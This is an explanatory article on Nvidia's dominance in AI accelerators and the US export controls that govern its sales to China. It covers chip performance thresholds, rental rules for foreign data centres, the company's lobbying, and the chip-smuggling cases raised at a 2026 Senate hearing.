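# Nvidia: AI chips, US export controls and Jensen Huang's views on AI risk

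## Why do attempts to control AI run through Nvidia's chips?

Nvidia is an American company that designs AI accelerators, the chips that do the parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded it in California in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games, which is why people still call its products graphics processing units, or GPUs. Drawing a game scene means doing the same small calculation for many pixels at once, and neural networks need similar arithmetic. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two of Nvidia's gaming cards and won the field's main competition by a wide margin. Nvidia then rebuilt its business around AI. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue.

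Huang has led Nvidia throughout, except for a short gap after he resigned on 12 November 2026. Eleven days later, after consulting senior US officials, the board voted unanimously to bring him back. It was confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors was still investigating press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board has also set up a committee to oversee export controls.

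Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has a little over 60% of all AI computing power, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest, according to a summary of its work, *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Epoch's figure is probably lower because it also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

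The lower number is more useful for thinking about control, though it dates from January 2026 and may have fallen since. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that shipments of Google's chips, called TPUs, doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022.) *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's output for all of 2026 at roughly 6 million chips. If most of those match its B300, which is about three and a half times as fast as an H100, Nvidia averages about 5 million H100-equivalents a quarter, which puts it far ahead of Google but doesn't give it a monopoly.

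Of the other rivals, AMD is the most similar to Nvidia because it sells general-purpose GPUs to anyone. Its data-centre revenue was $6.7 billion in the quarter before August 2026, which includes ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is further behind. Somala and Bye expect it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, each about half as fast as an H100. Together, those chips would have roughly 4% of Nvidia's total computing power.

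### What keeps Nvidia ahead

Part of Nvidia's lead comes from its software. In 2007 it released CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made libraries for running general calculations on its GPUs. Most AI researchers have built on CUDA ever since, so a new chip has to compete with software that people have spent more than fifteen years debugging. Analysts, including Futurum Group in *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*, often call CUDA a moat. Nvidia is still expanding its software business. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

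A rich enough customer can switch away from CUDA, however. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. A top Nvidia accelerator sells for around $30,000, at a profit margin of about 75%. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has roughly two-thirds of an H100's speed. A lab that spends billions on hardware can afford engineers to rewrite its software for a discount like that, but a university group mostly can't. CUDA therefore locks in small buyers more than big ones, and the big ones own most of the chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

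Networking is harder to match. Training a leading model took a handful of GPUs a decade ago. It now takes tens of thousands, which lose time whenever one has to wait for another's results. Nvidia wires 72 chips into a rack so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Epoch AI classifies 15–20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue as something other than computing, and most of that comes from networking equipment such as cables and switches. Rivals can also link large numbers of chips, and Google has connected thousands of TPUs into single systems for years. Huawei plans to make up for its weaker chips by joining 8,192 of them in what it calls a SuperPoD. Full-speed links among that many chips are impractical, so Huawei gives neighbouring chips faster connections than distant ones.

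Nvidia also has an advantage in supply because it reserves manufacturing capacity far ahead. It owns no chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes its processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing. AMD and Google also depend on TSMC. They lack Nvidia's reserved capacity, but could probably secure their own with money and a couple of years of planning.

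Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does, because US rules keep the most advanced lithography machines (which print the circuits) out of China. Somala and Bye doubt that China will have its own before 2030, and they expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until then.

### Chips as a point of control

Compute governance means steering who can build or use advanced AI by controlling or monitoring access to computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the standard statement of the case for it, starts from the three things a developer needs to train a model: algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are information, and so is the finished model, so once a copy is out, anyone can make another and no government can call it back. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects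 that can be in only one place at a time and can't be sent over the internet.

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A seller can exclude a buyer by refusing to supply chips, whereas secrecy about algorithms rarely keeps people out. Officials can also count chips and rate their speed, so rules can set numerical limits. Control is easier still because a few firms dominate each of the hardest steps in the supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC does most of the advanced manufacturing, and Nvidia does most of the design.

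The US government sets a speed threshold for chips and requires a licence to export anything faster to certain countries. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but American law still applies to them because the design and much of the manufacturing technology are American. Nvidia has to apply before it ships these chips, and officials can refuse or attach conditions. This lets officials learn where computing power is building up and influence who gets it by supervising a handful of companies instead of every AI developer in the world. The controls would be much less effective if a hundred firms sold equivalent chips from a dozen countries.

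One weakness of controlling AI through chips is that algorithms keep improving, so a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. If the requirement halves annually, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power reaches any given milestone four years after the leader. Defenders of controls can reply that the leader gets the same improvements and uses them to go further. That is a good answer if the aim is to keep a lead, but a poor one if the aim is to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading, because a developer can be far behind the leader and still have that ability.

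Smugglers also get around export controls by moving chips through third countries, and a company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent time on one in a foreign data centre. Smuggling matters somewhat less as the world's AI computing power grows. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a smuggled batch that matters today will be a small fraction of the total in two years. The same growth means that a fixed limit on chip speed covers more and more ordinary products unless regulators keep revising it.

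Nvidia objects that if American firms can't sell to China, Chinese firms will, and will use the revenue to improve their chips. The objection has some force, since domestic accelerators have passed half of the Chinese market and Nvidia's own forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. But Nvidia still dominates frontier training, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, which is also the source for the domestic market share. On Somala and Bye's account, manufacturing is Huawei's bottleneck, and the customers Huawei gains from a protected home market don't get SMIC the machines to make denser chips. Limits on chip sales therefore look much stronger alongside limits on chipmaking equipment than they would alone.

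### How the rules measure a chip

A rule based on speed needs a definition of speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does about 1,979 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives about the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from making its chip look slower by choosing a different format.

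BIS first used this calculation, though not yet the name, in its rule of October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a 600-gigabyte link. To avoid the licence requirement, Nvidia cut the link to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the calculating speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100, whose link ran at 900, and sold that version as the H800.

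The idea behind the link test was sensible, since large training runs need many chips to work together. But engineers can hide much of the delay from slower links by transferring data while the chips are calculating. The Chinese lab DeepSeek did this with its V3 model, which it trained on 2,048 H800s and released in December 2024.

By then BIS had dropped the link test. Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its connections, which covered the A800 and H800. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips, each under the limit, that together did the work of one large one. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 avoided the licence requirement only if its density was below 1.6, and one between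 1,600 and 2,400 only if its density was below 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit that last gap. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. Nvidia also restored the fast link, because the rule no longer covered links.

| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
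|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 80 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 |

By TPP, the H20 is about a seventh of an H100, but its memory is larger and faster. That is why Chinese companies wanted it and why Washington has argued over its sale since 2025. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, this takes about 17.5 milliseconds on an H20, which reads 4 terabytes a second, and about 21 milliseconds on an H100. The arithmetic for each token takes the H20 only half a millisecond, so for a single user the H20 is slightly faster than the H100.

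The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the model at once, because one pass through memory can serve all of them while the arithmetic grows with each. On these figures, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at around 40 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. Both numbers ignore the memory that each conversation takes up. Counting it would favour the H20, which has 26 gigabytes left after loading this model, against the H100's 10. Training a model and reading in a long prompt also depend mainly on arithmetic, so the H20 does poorly at both. But the 2023 formula had no term for memory, and models that write out pages of reasoning before they answer spend much of their time on work that the H20 does well.

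## Which Nvidia chips may China buy or rent, and should it be allowed to?

As of early December 2026, a Chinese company needs an American licence to buy an H200, the Nvidia chip one generation behind Blackwell, and has almost no chance of getting a licence for Blackwell chips. It can rent either in a foreign data centre, but rentals above a fairly low limit now require a licence too. Even the permitted purchases have mostly stopped, because Beijing restricts imports and Nvidia has stopped shipping.

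### From the H20 to the H200

The October 2023 limits did not cover memory, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly, without publishing a rule, that the company needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia had built the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it, so it took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders.

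The block lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that US officials had promised to grant licences, and in August the government issued the first ones in return for 15% of the revenue from the sales. This arrangement never had a clear legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Nvidia told investors that the government hadn't published any regulation requiring the payment. The licences hardly mattered, because China's internet regulator had by then summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20 (which Nvidia denied) and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to 26 October 2025.

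In December 2025, after an October summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200's TPP is about 15,800, the same as an H100's and nearly seven times the H20's. It also has 141 gigabytes of memory that runs at 4.8 terabytes a second, so it is good at training models as well as running them.

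BIS turned the announcement into a rule, which the Federal Register (2026) published on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse any application to send such chips to China. Under the new rule, it would judge each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The second limit adds memory to the formula. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and it seems to have based the limits on the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Blackwell's data-centre chips exceed both limits.

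An exporter must also show that supplying China won't delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. For each chip model, the total computing power it ships to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American users since launch. The model must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. These last two conditions stop Nvidia from selling another chip designed only for China, as it did with the H20, because such a chip would have no American sales.

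The security conditions rule out military users and require the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips over a network. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs BIS's approval to share the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of any model trained on them with anyone not named in the application. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The tests are easy to enforce because they happen before the chips leave. Most of the other conditions depend on what a Chinese buyer tells Nvidia about its customers, which American officials would struggle to check inside China.

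The rule covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to America first. The government then collects its 25% as an import tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes. This is legally safer than the 15% arrangement, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports but not on imports. Oddly, a Chinese company could get a licence to put H200s in Shanghai, but BIS still presumes it will refuse one for the same company to put them in Singapore.

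### Why approval brought few sales

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August but still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). It ended up selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. That is roughly 80,000 chips if each sold for $30,000.

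The main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It let several large internet companies have about 10,000 H200s each but withheld approval for larger imports. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, awaiting shipment to the mainland. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, or the reported number may be too high.

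If the figure of 600,000 H200s is even roughly right, China has passed up a great deal of computing power. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, and Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equal to about 750,000 H100s. Beijing was therefore blocking the equivalent of about four-fifths of what China's leading chip designer is expected to produce that year. Perhaps it thinks dependence on American chips is more dangerous than a shortage. It may also have counted on Chinese companies being able to rent chips abroad, which was still easy at that point.

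On 17 November Colette Kress, the finance chief who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. The timing suggests political caution, since Huang had resigned five days earlier and Washington had released a new export rule the day before. But Beijing's restrictions had already left Nvidia with little to lose. Nvidia's August forecast of zero was $2.4 billion too low, so its latest forecast of zero isn't conclusive.

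### Renting chips abroad

The new rule concerned renting. Export law has traditionally dealt with things that cross a border, and a Chinese engineer who logs in to a server in Malaysia doesn't move a chip across one. BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network fell outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent thousands of the Blackwell chips they weren't allowed to buy.

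Many people in Washington thought that BIS lacked the authority to change this. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to grant that authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an attempt to close a perceived "cloud loophole". The H200 rule came out in the same week. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the security and technology think tank IST, says the two moves sent mixed signals about American aims.

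BIS went ahead without the bill. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule controls the supply of chips and doesn't regulate remote access to them. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

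An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre can serve Chinese customers with up to about 760 of them before it reaches the 12,000,000 TPP at which the rule applies. With Nvidia's B300, which is around three and a half times as fast, the limit is about 220 chips, or roughly three full racks.

That is tiny compared with a leading laboratory's cluster, but it is enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so a company with 760 such chips could repeat the run in about five months. It would need far more chips to train a leading model of late 2026.

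The limit applies to each data centre and covers everything its Chinese customers rent there in total. Two Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre would exceed it, but one company could stay within it by renting 400 from each of two unconnected data centres. BIS partly addressed this by counting "linked" sites together, meaning sites networked to share work as a single system, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Training is hard to split across unlinked sites, but a company can easily run a finished model on them because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users.

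The rule should therefore restrict training more than everyday use. This fits its stated aim, which is to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS also exempted qualifying recommendation systems, the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next. That exemption could matter a lot to TikTok.

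A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS thinks these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that legally exported chips might reach a buyer who isn't allowed to have them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore keep adding these chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Washington has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore responded that it was consulting affected companies and didn't condone using ties to the country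 to get around other countries' laws, according to *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or cut back. Those that stay over the limit without a licence "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. This is a strong threat to a business that has to keep buying new Nvidia chips.

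Lawyers also dispute whether data centres could legally serve Chinese companies before the rule existed. BIS made assertions about this that Morrison Foerster call "contestable". The operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and Wiley Rein think export controls didn't bar such services until now. If BIS persuaded a court otherwise, companies could owe penalties for business they had good reason to think was legal.

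The research firm SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home and run them overseas. That would make the chips inside China, including those in Hong Kong, more valuable, and Chinese companies may press Beijing to let them in.

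### Should the United States sell?

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported. His argument is mostly about software. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write for CUDA, which makes CUDA more useful to everyone else. If they can't get Nvidia chips, they will write for Huawei's instead and fix Huawei's software as they go. Companies around the world use Chinese models, so if those models come to run best on Huawei hardware, those companies will have a reason to buy it. Export controls would then have helped Huawei become a global competitor by protecting its home market.

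Supporters of controls reply that China has good researchers and plenty of electricity, and that its main shortage is computing power. They argue that every H200 sold to China narrows the one gap the United States can control, and that China will build its own chip industry whatever Nvidia does.

The effect of selling H200s to China depends largely on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to the total. An H200 bought in place of a Huawei chip takes money and developers from Huawei and gives China only slightly more computing power. If China buys the H200 on top of the Huawei chips it would have bought anyway, Huawei loses nothing and China gains the H200's full computing power.

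For now, the second description looks closer to the truth. According to Somala and Bye, factory capacity limits Huawei's output more than demand does, so Huawei can probably sell whatever it makes. It also has few chips to spare for export, so there is less reason to fear that it will take over foreign markets, at least for a few years. Li reported that Chinese designers now have more than half of their home market, but both governments have kept that market short of Nvidia chips, so this share doesn't mean that Huawei would have sold less if more H200s had come in.

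Beijing's behaviour is an even bigger problem for Nvidia's argument. The United States allowed H200 sales to China in January, but China mostly kept the chips out. The Chinese government protects Huawei's market, and an American licence can't change that. Nvidia could fairly answer that Beijing learned from years of American controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but China was already trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, and lifting the controls now wouldn't make Beijing willing to rely on those suppliers again.

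The number of Nvidia chips that China has obtained despite the restrictions supports the other side. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is enough electricity to run roughly a million H100s, which have more computing power than Huawei will produce this year. These chips, and the cloud business that the rental rule has disrupted, suggest that Chinese companies can't get enough computing power from their own suppliers. They are weaker evidence about the effect of restricting Nvidia's sales in particular, because the limits on chipmaking machines also hold Huawei back, and Beijing chose to leave the H200s in Hong Kong.

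The same estimate is awkward for supporters of the controls, because it suggests that a great many chips got past the restrictions. A laboratory may also not need very many chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had altered to satisfy the first rule. The controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted.

Controls this leaky are unlikely to keep advanced AI out of China altogether, but they have a better chance of limiting how much of it China can run. A laboratory can train one excellent model on a modest share of a country's chips, but serving hundreds of millions of people, or running thousands of AI agents on research, uses computing power for as long as the work goes on. If the controls are meant to limit that kind of use, selling H200s works against them, and the few billion dollars a quarter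 that Nvidia has earned from those sales is a small return. The argument for selling would be stronger if Huawei's production caught up with demand, because each Nvidia chip sold would then take a sale from Huawei.

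## What has Nvidia fought in Washington, and have its arguments held up?

Nvidia did well in Washington in 2025. The government dropped a worldwide licensing rule that the company opposed, and Congress's annual defence bill left out a measure to put American chip buyers first. A year later Nvidia's position is much weaker. Congressional leaders have agreed to put three stricter measures into the next defence bill. Huang has also acknowledged that smugglers are getting Nvidia chips into China, after saying in May 2025 that there was no evidence of it.

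### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last full week in office. The rule sorted every country into one of three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China, Russia and about twenty other countries remained barred from buying them. The rest of the world, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Singapore, was capped at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that passed a security review could go well beyond the cap, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count towards it.

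Biden's officials worried that Chinese companies would get chips through third countries, and that developers would build their most important data centres wherever electricity was cheap. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, publicly called their export rule "misguided" and said it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He also complained that it covered technology found in ordinary gaming computers. Nvidia expected that buyers who couldn't get enough American chips would turn to other suppliers.

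Nvidia's complaint about gaming computers was weak, because the exemption for small orders would have covered almost anyone buying them. Nvidia had a better point about the rule's breadth, since it's hard to see why Switzerland needed a cap. The Trump administration agreed with Nvidia and announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS removed most of it in November 2026.

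Nvidia's claim about security looks worse now than it did then. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were all in the middle group, and Chinese companies later rented large numbers of Nvidia chips in that region. Washington is again controlling sales to some of the countries Nvidia wanted it to leave alone, this time with a licence requirement for those four and Brazil instead of caps on well over a hundred countries.

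### Putting American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo, as Bloomberg Law explained in *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). Nvidia said it never deprived American customers in order to serve anyone else, so the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist".

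That was hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own results. In November 2025 Huang announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out", which meant some customers were waiting for them. The chips Nvidia could sell to China were older models, so selling one there didn't necessarily mean one fewer Blackwell for an American buyer. But Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill. They may have seen a real shortage, or they may just have wanted a legal right to buy before other customers.

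Lawmakers left the measure out of the defence bill. The White House had reportedly opposed it after Nvidia protested (The Star, *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms*, 2025). Huang was in Washington on 3 December 2025 as the fight ended (Transport Topics, *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*).

Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the bill, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Federal lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed but give only a spending total for each quarter, so some of the $5 million may have gone on other issues. The sum is small for Nvidia, which now takes in that much revenue about every six minutes. The White House's opposition to the bill probably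 mattered more than Nvidia's spending.

Nvidia's victory didn't last long. In January 2026 BIS made H200 exporters show that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders, which is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Exactly a year after his visit, Huang listed among his principles in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first". That principle is hard to distinguish from the bill Nvidia had fought.

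### Three measures in the next defence bill

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, soon after Trump approved H200 sales. His draft required the government to notify Congress when any chip at least as capable as the H20 was to be sold to an adversary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). In January the committee approved a version that also banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). By July the bill was in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, and senators had cut the ban to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks's office.

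The ban would change little at first, because BIS already refuses Blackwell licences for China by default. But BIS can change its policy whenever the president wants, and Trump said in 2025 that he was open to selling China a downgraded Blackwell. A statute would take that choice away from him for 18 months.

Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200. I expect this part would do less, because Mast modelled it on the system for reviewing arms sales. Under that system, Congress has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never stopped a sale that way.

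This power is probably weaker than it sounds.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften these provisions. Huang argues against such bans on the grounds that the United States does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He makes the same argument for selling to China, and Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 weakens it in both cases.

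The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track where their exported AI chips are or keep checking that buyers still have them. The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but wouldn't face an outright ban. The MATCH Act partly addresses Nvidia's warning that controls help Huawei, because Huawei can't meet the extra demand for its chips if its manufacturer can't get better machines.

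On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three measures to the defence bill. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, so details could still change, and both chambers had yet to vote on it. The measures are likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

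### What Nvidia said about smuggling

At the end of April 2025, the AI company Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales". In May, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack.

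Smugglers can, however, send whole servers as ordinary freight with false paperwork. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers had relabelled some of the chips with a fake brand name. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. Prosecutors say the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to count, but the charges are still unproven.

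At $30,000 a chip, the two cases would cover about 89,000 chips, even if every server in the second one had gone to China. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has restricted chips equivalent to roughly a million H100s. Either that estimate is much too high or these cases account for less than a tenth of the trade. Smugglers try not to leave records, so nobody can say with much confidence which is right, but even the lower figure contradicts the claim that there is "no evidence".

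Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written statement he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government. He also said he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. This is a much narrower claim than the one he made in Taipei. It depends on what Nvidia believed about its customers, so it could be true even if they diverted many chips.

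Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The public evidence shows that Huang was wrong about diversion, but it doesn't settle whether he lied. To show that he did, investigators would need to find out what Nvidia's staff had told him by May 2025. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter.

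### Megaspeed

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became an official Nvidia partner in November 2023. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations, and Singapore has been investigating it since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. In June 2025 officials from both countries inspected its premises, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

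Megaspeed's internal records list $13.3 billion of contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One entry records a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, and another a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems are racks, the order for 440 covered nearly 32,000 chips, with more computing power than 70,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for an entire middle-group country was the equivalent of 50,000 H100s.

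Both entries in these records are part of an agreement to supply computing power from overseas data centres, and Chinese companies had good grounds to think that renting chips this way was legal at the time. The records don't show smuggling. Reuters found nothing in the documents about hardware reaching China or about who ended up using the computing power. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no authority has found that it broke the rules.

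The Commerce Department nevertheless added Megaspeed and Apex to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. The department can blacklist a company without proving that diversion has happened. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the decision.

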